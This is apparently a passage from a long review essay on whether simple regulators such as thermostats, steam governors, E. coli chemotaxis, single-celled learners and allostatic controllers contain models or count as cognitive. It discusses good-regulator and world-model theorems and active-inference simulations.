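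Wentworth's second repair covers a regulator that must store information before it knows what it will need. Suppose an animal surveys a valley at dawn but finds out only at noon whether it will be short of food, water or shelter. Wentworth shows that such a regulator must store the Bayesian probabilities, in some encoding, if it decides optimally, receives its information in stages, stores as little as it can, and faces later problems varied enough that any difference in those probabilities would matter in at least one of them.

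A thermostat has only one problem to solve and almost nothing to remember, so this argument gives no reason to think that it contains a model. The argument also suggests that models are for keeping information whose use isn't yet known. But it assumes an agent that decides optimally and stores only the minimum information it needs, and real animals do neither.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers every good regulator. An observer first chooses a set of good states for the agent and its environment together. The agent is a good regulator if this set contains a region that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that go with it in that region. The paper proves that these beliefs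 change consistently as the agent acts and senses.

If the room's temperature in the earlier thermostat example never changes by more than half a degree before the device responds, the room is between 18.5°C and 21°C whenever the heater is on. The observer can therefore interpret "on" as a belief that the temperature is in that range, and "off" as a belief that it is between 19°C and 21.5°C. When the reading reaches 21°C, the thermostat switches off, and its "belief" changes as the evidence warrants.

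Virgo and colleagues show how little the theorem may imply by applying it to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so a belief that never changes. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, but they have no measure of how trivial a model is. They also stress that an observer has to decide what counts as the agent, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal. The theorem therefore gives exact conditions under which people can describe a system as having beliefs, but no criterion for when that description is appropriate.

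*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can pursue many different goals, each made up of several steps, its choices are enough to work out how its environment behaves. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of attempts, and the agent must choose between seeing it open at most *r* times in a hundred attempts and seeing it open more than *r* times. A competent agent chooses the second goal when *r* is 10 and the first when *r* is 50. It switches when *r* is about 30, which reveals the probability that the door opens.

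If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* is the estimate from the agent's choices, the theorem guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

Here *n* is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and the agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible probability. For *P* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. This maximum shrinks as the agent gets better or can handle longer goals.

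A second theorem shows that agents whose goals extend only to the next moment can be optimal even though we can learn nothing about the probabilities from their choices, because they need to know only which action is best. Together, the two theorems imply that agents start to need a model roughly where the rankings would suggest, above a thermostat and somewhere among agents with goals that take several steps.

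However, they don't show that an agent compares possible actions. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the first theorem, because it would contain the information, but an agent could use it without planning. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof does not establish how an agent uses its model.

The proof also assumes that the agent observes its environment fully and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the estimate is less accurate, and the conclusion holds only if they achieve more than half the best possible probability of success.

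### Whether a governor infers

Arguments against seeing inference in simple regulators often rely on James Watt's governor for steam engines. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes how it works. The engine turns a spindle that carries two metal balls on arms. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. If the engine slows too much, the balls drop and the valve opens.

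In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that cognition might not be computation. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The governor has no such sequence of steps, because the arms and the engine affect each other continuously. Van Gelder concluded that it works without representations and that the brain might too. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) replies that a system can compute by changing continuously, as some neural networks do.

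In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) applied active inference to the Watt governor, a standard example of a device without representations. They wrote down a generative model of a steam engine and derived equations in which the governor "perceives" and "acts" so as to reduce prediction error. The resulting system behaves like a governor. They argue that the generative model is an observer's description and need not correspond to anything inside the device. If nearly any system can be described this way, the fact that a brain can be too explains little about cognition, though the mathematics may still be useful for building models.

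This as-if objection also applies to the thermostat, since an engineer learns nothing new from describing it as a predictor. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* observes that one can describe a thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature and making the prediction come true, but that it is easier to think of it as a feedback system.

Defenders of the theory accept part of this. Friston and colleagues call the free energy principle almost tautological. Seth and colleagues distinguish between being a model and having one, though they say the difference comes in degrees. They suggest that a governor is a model only from an observer's standpoint, while a brain is better described as having a model that it uses to make inferences. They judge the hypothesis that a system has a model by whether it leads to new predictions that turn out to be correct.

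Putting an ice cube on a thermostat's coil shows how the test could work. A controller with a model of the room might treat a sudden fall of ten degrees as a faulty reading, because rooms don't cool that fast, and leave the heater off. An ordinary thermostat turns the heater on. Someone who assumed it had a model of the room would predict the wrong behaviour, while someone who knew about the coil and the contact would predict it correctly. The test seems good, but it relies on someone finding a case in which the two hypotheses predict different behaviour, and the lookup table example shows that there may not be one.

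### Whether regulation is enough for agency

Nave argues that the free energy principle does not distinguish a mechanism that keeps something stable from an organism that produces itself. This objection would remain even if everyone agreed on which systems have models. Her example of such a mechanism is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which keeps the supply at a constant 400 kilovolts. It forecasts demand and the effects of the weather, and prepares reserves. It also depends on its own success in a weak sense, because it runs on electricity.

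But if the power fails, the centre's wires and transistors stay intact, and it can resume when the power returns. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane constantly break down, and the metabolism that repairs them also depends on them. Without energy, the bacterium falls apart irreparably. Nave concludes that only a system like this can have its own existence as a goal. She says a theory based only on stability must either treat goals as a convenient way of talking or attribute them to pendulums too.

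Her example also shows that the rankings have little to do with this kind of agency. A control centre that forecasts and prepares could rank above a bacterium because its predictions are more sophisticated, but Nave would still regard only the bacterium as an agent.

Ashby would have accepted the pendulum as a case of selection, because he held that every machine "selects" as it moves towards equilibrium. He thought interesting cases differ from trivial ones only in scale. Pezzulo and Levin similarly hold that the set point of a homeostatic system is already a goal, though a very small one, and they point out that an egg cell becomes a thinking animal without any sudden step. This gradual development is a good reason to doubt a sharp boundary between systems with minds and those without. It is weaker as a reply to Nave, because the egg cell produces and repairs itself from the beginning.

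Another reply is to add what is missing. Seth and colleagues suggest that a model of a biological boundary can include the processes by which the organism produces itself. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good states could be all those in which the system still exists. Either addition might distinguish the bacterium from the control centre, but the distinction would then depend on self-production, which is close to conceding Nave's point. Establishing agency would also not settle whether a system feels anything, since making self-production a condition on consciousness needs a separate argument.

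### What a thermostat might believe or feel

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat, namely that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heater is on or about its own beliefs. McCarthy granted that people can understand thermostats well without ascribing beliefs to them, but he used them as an example because they make it easy to see what ascribing a belief involves. He thought such ascriptions would be more useful for machines whose workings people understood less well. The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 that a theory of mind should begin from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't.

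In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers asked what it might be like to be a thermostat. He considered the possibility that experience accompanies information wherever it occurs. A thermostat with three states (heating, cooling and doing nothing) might then have three very simple experiences, perhaps comparable to seeing black, white and grey, without thought or a sense of self. Chalmers called the idea speculative, but he noted that there is no obvious place for experience to stop as one moves down from people to mice to simpler creatures.

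McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has beliefs needs very different support from Chalmers's proposal that it might have experiences. An observer may ascribe a belief to a thermostat because doing so is a useful way to describe what the device does. That usefulness would not make it true that the thermostat feels anything, and on Chalmers's proposal the thermostat could have experiences without predicting anything.

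## Bacterial chemotaxis as the simplest active inference

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no neurons, but it can find food by following chemical gradients, an ability called chemotaxis. Corcoran and colleagues modelled the lowest grade of their ranking on this bacterium. Biologists understand the mechanism of chemotaxis unusually well, so we can check how closely the model fits and how much prediction the bacterium needs.

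### Runs, tumbles and a short memory

The cell swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella, but it cannot steer. When the flagella all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When some turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, ending up facing a new and largely random direction.

In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown used a microscope that followed a single swimming cell in three dimensions. Runs lasted about 0.9 seconds on average and tumbles about 0.14 seconds. A tumble changed the cell's direction by 68° on average, compared with 90° if every new direction were equally likely. Runs up a gradient of an amino acid were longer than usual, while runs down it were about as long as runs with no gradient, so the cell climbs mainly by prolonging its runs up the gradient.

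To perform chemotaxis, a bacterium must detect whether conditions are improving. Large cells such as amoebae can compare chemical concentrations at opposite ends of the cell. Small, fast bacteria instead compare concentrations over time, as Endres (2026) explains in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*.

Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY. CheY carrying a phosphate makes the flagella more likely to turn clockwise. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate from any CheY that still carries one, and the cell keeps running.

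With only these parts, a cell in a rich patch would hardly ever tumble. A slower process prevents this. When CheA is less active than usual, enzymes raise its activity by adding methyl groups to the receptors, and when it is too active, they lower it by removing them. The number of methyl groups thus reflects the attractant concentration over the last several seconds, and CheA's activity depends on how the present concentration differs from the recent one. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2021) found that the response to a small change in attractant faded with a time constant of about ten seconds.

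Unlike a thermostat set to 20°C, the bacterium responds to changes in concentration and not to the level. Once it has adapted, it therefore tumbles about as often in a uniformly rich solution as in a uniformly poor one.

### How much the cell finds out

If an attractant's concentration rises by about 20% per millimetre, a cell swimming straight up the gradient at 20 micrometres per second meets an increase of only 0.4% during a one-second run. It has to detect this increase from molecules that arrive at random.

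Mattingly and colleagues exposed 442 immobilised cells to small steps in concentration and used fluorescence to follow the activity of CheA. From these responses, the noise in CheA's activity and the movements of swimming cells, they calculated how much information this activity carries about whether the concentration is rising or falling. In the gradient above, it carries just under 0.01 bits per second. A cell would need one bit per run, or about one bit per second, to determine before each tumble whether it was heading up or down the gradient.

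The cell can still climb, because the maximum speed falls more slowly than the information does:

*v*/*v*₀ ≤ *F* √[ln 2 · *I* / (12 *D*ᵣ)]

Here *v* is the average speed up the gradient, *v*₀ is the swimming speed, *I* is the information in bits per second, and *D*ᵣ measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course. *F* depends on how the cell runs and tumbles, and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. The maximum *v* is proportional to the square root of *I*, so a cell with a hundredth of the information can climb at most a tenth as fast. With 0.01 bits per second, the limit is about 6% of the swimming speed.

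When Mattingly and colleagues tracked cells in real gradients, the cells climbed at about 66% of the maximum speed their information allowed. In the example, the cells' speed would be about 0.9 micrometres per second, or a millimetre in 20 minutes.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) found in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* that, in very shallow gradients, the cell captures at most about 1.4% of the information that an ideal sensor could extract from the same molecules. This contradicts Howard Berg and Edward Purcell's 1977 argument that bacteria sense gradients almost as well as physics permits, and that the random arrival of molecules sets the limit. Noise inside the cell accounts for the lost information, and *Multiple sources of slow activity fluctuations in a bacterial chemosensory network* traces part of that noise to the methylation system that provides the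 cell's memory.

Endres argues that this inefficiency may do little harm. Noise lengthens some runs and shortens others, but equally whether the cell is heading up or down the gradient, so in shallow gradients the effects cancel on average. The bacterium climbs without working out where the food is, but the slime mould *Dictyostelium* estimates the direction of the gradient and then moves that way, so noise can send it in the wrong direction. His argument assumes that the noise is fairly simple and that the cell's response is proportional to the gradient. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that information limits the bacterium's speed, and Endres proposes varying the internal and external noise separately to see which matters.

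### The minimal model and the real bacterium

The creature in Corcoran and colleagues' minimal model expects attractant to occupy its receptors, so each empty receptor produces a prediction error. It adds up the errors and compares the total with the previous one. Suppose 40 of its 100 receptors were empty a moment ago. The creature runs if 35 are empty now, because the total error has fallen, and tumbles if 45 are empty.

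Corcoran and colleagues are frank about how limited this creature is:

- It gives every error the same weight, however unreliable the reading.
- It cannot build a map of where it has been, so it may swim back to a patch it has already found to be poor.
- It cannot use things that tend to accompany nutrient, such as the weather or the presence of other organisms.
- When it leaves a patch, it cannot choose where to go next.

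They compare the creature to Ashby's homeostat. Both try changes at random, but the creature's tumble changes only its heading, not the rule it follows.

The change in error determines whether the creature runs or tumbles, and the creature doesn't work out what either would lead to. Corcoran and colleagues call running and tumbling "policies", which could wrongly suggest that it weighs one against the other.

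Real *E. coli* does better. It combines readings over time and adjusts its probability of tumbling. Corcoran and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Andrews and colleagues, which found that its chemotaxis approximates an optimal Kalman filter. This is a standard method of estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction)

If the prediction is 100, the reading is 110 and *K* is 0.2, the new estimate is 102. The filter sets *K* close to 1 when readings are much more reliable than predictions, and close to 0 when they are much less reliable. Because this filtering is a form of Bayesian inference, Corcoran and colleagues say we can describe chemotaxis as a descent on variational free energy.

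Baltieri and colleagues showed that we can also describe a steam governor this way, but the finding about *E. coli* is more informative because measurements could have revealed poor filtering. A cell that averaged its readings for too long or too briefly would perform worse. The 1.4% figure is consistent with the finding, because noise in the signal limits even the best filter. But a Kalman filter of this kind estimates the present state, so finding one in a bacterium is evidence of inference about the present and gives no reason to think that the bacterium compares futures.

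### A simulated bacterium that compares actions

A simulation can produce the same behaviour with a richer model. In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) simulated an agent that could observe whether the gradient ahead was positive or negative, and could either run or tumble. The agent preferred positive gradients but had to learn what its actions did, such as how likely a run was to keep it in a positive gradient.

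While learning, each agent chose its actions in one of four ways: pursuing positive gradients, seeking information about the effects of its actions, combining the two by minimising expected free energy, or acting at random. Tschantz and colleagues then placed agents with the learned models 400 units from the source of the chemical and gave each 1,000 steps to approach it. In this test all the agents minimised expected free energy, so any difference came from what they had learned.

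| How the agent chose actions while learning | Accuracy of the learned model | Ability to climb the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Positive gradients and information | Lower than with information alone | Learned in the fewest steps |
| Positive gradients only | Lowest | 36% could not climb even after 4,000 steps of learning |
| Information only | Highest, with random | All could climb, but took longer to learn |
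| Random | Highest, with information only | All could climb, but took longer to learn |

One of the failed agents had learned a model in which tumbling was the better way to stay in a positive gradient. It therefore tumbled constantly and never ran often enough to correct the model. Tschantz and colleagues call this a "bad bootstrap". When they gave a similarly mistaken model to an agent that also valued information, it tumbled for about 900 steps. By then it had little left to learn from tumbling, so it tried running and found that running worked.

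The agents that learned fastest had less accurate models than those that explored at random. They had learned a lot about running up a gradient but much less about the situations they avoided. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preference, the agents learned about running down the gradient instead. A model can therefore guide action well because it is selective. Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, had already shown that an agent can seek light with a simple model that bears little resemblance to its environment.

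Tschantz and colleagues do not present the simulation as a realistic model of bacteria. The agent senses whether it is facing the source, which *E. coli* cannot do, and it learns the effects of running. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* says that in a real bacterium, evolution has set the basic expectations and the genome encodes them.

The agent also scores its actions by their expected results and sometimes acts to gain information, so it appears to meet Corcoran and colleagues' criterion for cognition, at least for one step ahead. Their minimal creature climbs the gradient in much the same way but doesn't meet the criterion. The two would behave differently during learning, or after the effects of running and tumbling changed.

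### Whether chemotaxis is cognitive

Many biologists and philosophers think a criterion for cognition that excludes bacteria places its origin too late in evolution. Pamela Lyon, Fred Keijzer, Detlev Arendt and Michael Levin helped establish the term "basal cognition" in 2021. The term covers the basic processes by which organisms keep track of their surroundings and act appropriately, including those that evolved long before nervous systems. It does not imply that bacteria are conscious.

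One argument for calling chemotaxis cognitive is that it has the main parts of cognition in a simple form. The cell senses, remembers, combines signals and acts, and its actions change what it senses next. Keijzer and two colleagues argued in 2006 that minimal cognition consists of this coordination of sensing and movement. On their view, swimming towards a sugar counts as minimal cognition, while producing an enzyme to digest it is only metabolism.

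The cell can also make a kind of mistake. In 2021 experiments by Mattingly and colleagues, *E. coli* swam towards a chemical that resembles the amino acid aspartate but that the cells cannot use as food. This suggests that they respond to a sign of food rather than to nourishment itself. They can do little about a misleading sign, because their methyl groups record how concentrated the chemical was, not whether it was worth reaching.

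Pezzulo and Levin define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, a definition they attribute to the psychologist William James. They use it to find intelligence in single cells and even in networks of genes. Chemotaxis is a weak example because *E. coli* has only two means, one of which is turning at random.

The main objection is that these standards are too broad. A robot vacuum cleaner also senses, remembers and moves, and its actions change what it senses. Defenders could add that only living things count, but then the classification would depend largely on whether something is alive. Corcoran and colleagues exclude the bacterium because it does not compare possible actions, while Kiverstein and Sims include microbes because they find allostatic control in them.

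The narrower use of "cognitive" seems more helpful for a ranking. Even if all living things are cognitive, biologists still need a term for those that can compare possible actions.

### Learning in single cells

The minimal creature does not learn, and a ten-second memory would not allow much learning either. But some single cells remember for far longer. The simplest form of learning is habituation, in which an organism gradually stops responding to a harmless stimulus. In associative learning, an organism comes to treat one stimulus as a sign of another, as Pavlov's dogs did.

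The evidence for habituation is strong. *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism about a millimetre long, contracts when jolted and can't feed while contracted. After repeated taps it contracts less often. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* reports that researchers at Harvard gave each cell 60 taps, let it rest for one to five hours, and then gave it 60 more. The cells largely recovered their response during the rest but lost it faster the second time. This suggests that a slower memory outlasts the habituation, as it does in animals.

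UCSF (2026) announced that *Stentor* learns with molecular machinery like that of neurons, but the similarity is only partial. According to the abstract of the study, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), drugs that block protein production made *Stentor* habituate faster, contrary to their effects in animals.

Associative learning has been harder to establish. In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire baited with bacteria among single-celled *Paramecium*. More and more cells clung to it, and they still did so when she lowered a clean wire. Critics replied that the bait had left bacteria in the water, which would attract the cells without any learning. According to *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"*, a later study reproduced Gelber's main results but found that stirring the water before the final test abolished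 the effect. That supports the critics, though the stirring might also have erased a memory. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) argued that biologists had dismissed Gelber's work too readily.

In 2026 Samuel Gershman and colleagues reported associative learning in *Stentor*, in a preprint described by the news site Refractor. They gave cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. The cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, and then the response faded. The rise would be expected if the cells had learned that the weak tap predicts the strong one. That interpretation depends on controls for sensitisation, an increased response to all stimuli after a strong one.

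*E. coli* also has memories that last longer than methylation. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* (2026) describes a study that tracked individual cells as their surroundings switched between rich and poor. Cells that had been through rapid changes adapted better than cells from stable conditions, and the memory lasted across generations. The study measured growth rather than swimming, and proteins left over from earlier conditions might explain part of the effect. Other microbes seem to prepare for regular events; *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports this in an amoeba.

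None of this meets Corcoran and colleagues' criterion. Very simple mechanisms can produce habituation, and *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits for it. Even a *Stentor* that has learned to treat a weak tap as a warning may contract when it feels one without comparing contracting with staying extended. Corcoran and colleagues would accept seeking information for later foraging as evidence of cognition. A tumbling bacterium does sample a new direction, but it tumbles more when attractant is falling than when it is rising, and nobody has shown that it tumbles to gain information.

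## Allostasis and whether anticipation needs a model of the future

A bacterium that climbs a gradient responds to changes in concentration after they happen. Many organisms, like the animal that eats at dusk, also prepare for changes. Corcoran and colleagues place that animal just below the boundary of cognition, because it prepares without comparing possible actions. Kiverstein and Sims think this kind of preparation is already cognitive. To judge between these views, we need to know what an organism must have to prepare.

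### Set points and whether bodies defend them

The physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the term "homeostasis" in the 1920s. In the textbook version, each vital variable has a set point, and a deviation from it triggers a correction. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer criticised this picture as too restrictive and too reactive. Blood pressure and body temperature, for example, rise and fall over the day even when nothing is wrong. Sterling and Eyer proposed "allostasis", or stability through change, in which the brain adjusts many parts of the body together to meet the demands it expects.

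Allostasis was meant to replace the defence of set points, but researchers disagree about whether it is a separate kind of control. Evidence of anticipation is older than the word "homeostasis". Ivan Pavlov's work on digestion showed that the stomach and pancreas release enzymes before an animal eats. Some recent definitions of homeostasis include anticipation, and Corcoran and colleagues think that adjustable set points fit Cannon's original idea better than rigid ones.

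Engineers distinguish feedback, which corrects an error, from feedforward, which responds to something that predicts an error. Conant and Ashby's cow uses both, since its skin detects cold air before its blood cools. *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control* (Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues, 2022) suggests studying allostasis with control theory. From that standpoint, allostasis looks like ordinary feedforward applied to the body, usually alongside feedback.

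Suppose a cold spell lowers an animal's temperature by 1 unit per step. The animal's heating can cancel this loss, but it takes 3 steps to start working. A reactive controller turns the heating on as soon as the temperature starts to fall, and by the time the heat arrives the animal has cooled by 3 units. An anticipatory controller turns the heating on 3 steps before the cold usually comes, so the heat and the cold arrive together and the temperature doesn't fall.

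If the cold comes 3 steps late one day, the heating runs for 3 steps with no cold to offset it, and the animal ends up 3 units too warm. If the cold never comes, the animal keeps warming until something else turns the heating off, which is a good reason to keep a reactive loop as well.

The anticipatory controller needs only a timer. It doesn't compute what would happen if it left the heating off, though whoever set the timer may have compared the two options.

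### Three layers of control

*Allostatic Self-efficacy* (Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues, 2016) combines correction and preparation in a theory of how the human brain regulates the body. In the lowest of the theory's three layers, reflex arcs compare a sensed bodily state with an expected one and correct the difference. Circuits in the middle layer change the expected state. The top layer monitors how well the other two are working.

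A set point in this theory is a probability distribution over bodily states, with a mean and a spread that can both change. If the distribution is normal, with mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, the surprise of a reading *x* is

(*x* − *m*)² / 2*σ*²

plus a term that does not depend on the reading. Suppose an animal's brain expects a heart rate of 70 beats per minute, with a standard deviation of 10. At 70 beats the first term is zero. Then the animal sees a predator, and the middle layer raises the expected rate to 120. The heart is still beating at 70, but the first term is now 50²/200 = 12.5, and the reflexes speed up the heart until the error disappears. The body prepares to run although nothing inside it was wrong.

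The spread, *σ*, determines how strictly the body holds to the mean. A deviation of 10 beats per minute contributes 0.5 to surprise if *σ* is 10, and 2 if *σ* is 5. Corcoran and colleagues suggest that the body holds its core temperature to a narrower range than its heart rate.

They also consider the objection that the animal in the predator example is merely reacting to an external threat instead of an internal one. They reply that its body still changes ahead of a need, without any prior internal disturbance. That seems right, but it also shows how little allostasis can involve, since an inherited reflex that made the heart race at the sight of a hawk's outline would fit the same description.

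The top layer estimates the brain's ability to regulate the body. This estimate falls if errors persist whatever the brain does. Stephan and colleagues propose that fatigue is an early response to this failure, and that depression follows if the sense of having no control spreads to other parts of life. They set out predictions that could test this hypothesis. This layer is sophisticated, but it assesses how regulation has gone and need not compare possible actions.

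### Simulations of a moving set point

In *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, Khan and Lowe (2024) tested whether moving a set point helps a simulated agent survive. The agent's energy fell by 0.03 per step, and it died if its energy reached zero. Food appeared with a probability of 20% at each step, and a meal restored 0.4. The agent also needed company but could survive without it.

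The set point for energy began at 0.7. In two of the four versions, a simulated stress hormone could move it. The hormone's level depended on how much the agent's surprise had changed and on how undecided the agent was between its possible actions. Khan and Lowe ran each version ten times, for up to 300 steps per run.

| Version | Average share of the run survived |
|---|---|
| Fixed set point | 41% |
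| Fixed set point, with learning | 68% |
| Moving set point | 89% |
| Moving set point, with learning | 96% |

In the third version, the set point rose to about 0.81 on average, so the agent ate sooner and carried a larger reserve. A fixed set point of 0.81 might have worked just as well, but none of the four versions had one. The hormone responds to surprise and indecision rather than forecasting a particular shortage, and the larger reserve gives some protection against whatever happens next.

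All four versions, including the "homeostatic" one, chose their actions by expected free energy. Because all of them already evaluated actions, the experiment can't show that moving a set point is itself a way of evaluating them.

In 2022, Tschantz and colleagues simulated homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed control of the body, and some of the ways control can fail. Each kind of control corresponded to a different generative model, though all three reduce the difference between expected and actual bodily sensations. If allostatic control can work with a different model from goal-directed control, an agent can prepare without planning. The simulations show that this is possible, but not that any particular animal works this way.

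### A creature with a clock

The hierarchical creature in Corcoran and colleagues' ranking uses an internal clock to prepare for cold nights. Like their minimal creature, it runs and tumbles in search of nutrient, but it lives in a liquid that thickens in the cold, so swimming at night takes more energy. At first the creature treats the extra energy use as a sign that it is in a poor patch, and tumbles more often. Over time it comes to model the extra energy use as tied to a phase of its clock, regardless of what it does. It then schedules the chemical processes that use the most energy for the warmer part of the day.

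The creature can't sense light or temperature. It infers only that something outside it changes once a day. Corcoran and colleagues use the story to illustrate what a slower level can do, and they don't suggest that real organisms acquired their clocks this way.

On an unusually cold morning the creature becomes active at its normal time and uses more energy than it should. Corcoran and colleagues call this a kind of false inference, because the creature acts as if the morning were ordinary. Its model gives the daily pattern more weight than a single morning's evidence. This usually helps, because most departures from the pattern are brief, but it doesn't help when the pattern itself changes, as it does for travellers with jet lag.

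The example also makes it less clear what Corcoran and colleagues mean when they say cognition requires detachment from the present. A circadian clock keeps running without an outside signal, so it is already detached in one sense. They acknowledge that slower levels detach a creature from its momentary sensations by representing longer stretches of time and filtering out detail, but they reserve cognition for creatures whose representations are "fully detached".

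The hierarchical creature's model contains only the course of events it expects, and nothing about what would follow if it stayed active all night. The counterfactual creature can work out how tumbling would turn out in a sunny world and in a shady one, and choose accordingly. The criterion is therefore better understood as requiring an agent to represent alternatives, since a clock can be detached from the present without representing any.

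### Microbes that prepare

When *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth, its surroundings get warmer almost immediately, and oxygen runs low later, as it moves into the gut. *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (Tagkopoulos et al., 2008) tested whether the bacterium treats warmth as a sign that oxygen is about to fall. A cell that only reacted would keep using oxygen-based respiration until oxygen ran low. The team grew cells in bioreactors, changed either the temperature (between 25°C and 37°C) or the oxygen level, and measured gene activity across the genome.

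Warming turned down many of the same genes as a loss of oxygen, including genes for oxygen-based respiration, even though oxygen was plentiful. The correlation between the two responses was 0.39. A general reaction to stress is an unlikely explanation, because the response to oxygen loss had a correlation of only 0.11 with the response to osmotic stress and −0.06 with that to ultraviolet light.

Alternatively, the cell's chemistry might have made the two responses inseparable. To test this, the team evolved bacteria in an environment where warming came before a rise in oxygen. The two responses quickly stopped occurring together, which suggests that the original link was an adaptation to the usual order of events.

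The team also simulated how such a link could evolve. They let networks of genes and proteins mutate at random and favoured those that produced a food-harvesting protein when food was available. In the hardest environment they describe in detail, food arrived shortly after either of two signals, but not after both together.

One network that evolved there worked like a timer. The first signal produced a protein that started production of the harvesting protein but blocked the last step. When the signal ended, this protein broke down, and the harvesting protein appeared just as the food did. The second signal worked similarly through another protein. If both signals arrived together, each inactivated the protein that the other had produced, and the cell saved its energy.

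In 2009 Mitchell and colleagues reported anticipation in yeast, which experiences heat during fermentation and damaging oxygen compounds later, when it switches to respiration. Heat prepared the yeast for the oxygen compounds by turning on genes that were essential against them but useless or even harmful against heat.

These cases cast doubt on the claim by Stephan and colleagues that anticipatory control "necessarily requires a model capable of generating predictions". Stephan and colleagues rely partly on Conant and Ashby's theorem, but a "model" in that theorem is only a mapping from states to responses. Sennesh and colleagues similarly say that allostasis requires a model of changing conditions in the body. Both claims are plausible for a brain that must coordinate many organs in varied circumstances, but for a single reliable cue, a chemical link with the right delay is enough. That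 link could be called a model of the future only in the weak sense that a heater's timer could.

### Whether allostasis is enough for cognition

Kiverstein and Sims rely on the microbes to argue against the criterion that Corcoran and colleagues propose. Their argument has four premises:

1. In allostatic control, an organism acts ahead of time, guided by a model, to avoid a deviation that the model predicts.
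2. Such an organism accepts a cost now to avoid a larger one later, so it selects actions that minimise expected free energy.
3. Microbes without nervous systems do this.
4. Selecting actions in this way is enough for cognition, and requiring an organism to imagine alternatives as well over-intellectualises it.

The conclusion is that microbes are cognitive. Corcoran and colleagues could accept the third premise if it means only that microbes prepare for future conditions. But they hold that expected free energy arises only when an agent evaluates policies, and they don't think preparing requires this. They reject the fourth premise if "selecting" can happen without any comparison.

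The second premise matters most, because "selects" can mean two things. Suppose a cell loses 1 unit of growth if it shuts down oxygen-based respiration early, and 5 if it is caught unprepared. If a loss of oxygen follows warming 80% of the time, a cell that prepares loses 1 unit and a cell that waits loses 4 on average. An agent that compared these losses would prepare, but so would a cell that represents neither loss and in which warming simply turns down the relevant genes.

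The two would behave differently if the odds changed. At 10%, waiting loses only 0.5 units on average, so an agent that compared the options and knew the new odds would wait. The cell would go on preparing until selection changed its genes. In the experiment on *E. coli*, the link disappeared over generations in an environment where it no longer helped, as we would expect of an inherited response. The microbes' behaviour may well minimise expected free energy in the sense that it has better results than the alternatives, but that doesn't mean any microbe evaluated those alternatives.

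Kiverstein and Sims also cite the simulations of chemotaxis in which agents that minimised expected free energy did best at learning a model suited to guiding action. Programmers built those agents to score their actions this way. The agents' success suggests that the method is useful, but it isn't evidence that *E. coli* uses it.

They could make a better case from Corcoran and colleagues' own paper. Corcoran and colleagues write in a footnote that expected free energy was already implicit in the predator example, because the animal tolerates bodily errors for a while to avoid being eaten. This nearly grants the second premise for what the paper presents as ordinary allostasis. The concession seems unnecessary, because in the three-layer theory the sight of the predator changes the set point and the reflexes act to reach it. The animal can therefore tolerate the errors without comparing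 them with anything.

The term "allostasis" covers very different kinds of behaviour. Corcoran and colleagues apply it both to daily rhythms and to buying food before one is hungry. Kiverstein and Sims illustrate it with a hiker who fills water flasks before crossing a desert. The hiker probably compares possible futures, but we can't infer from this that yeast does too.

Kiverstein and Sims might reply that no sharp boundary separates the hiker from the yeast. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, use one scheme to explain conditioned responses, habits and goal-directed behaviour, and suggest how evolution could have led from simple controllers to hierarchical ones. But gradual evolution can still produce a new ability, and one scheme can include different computations. According to Caria and Pezzulo's *Emotion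 and allostatic control*, organisms always minimise variational free energy, while minimising expected free energy is optional and belongs to planning.

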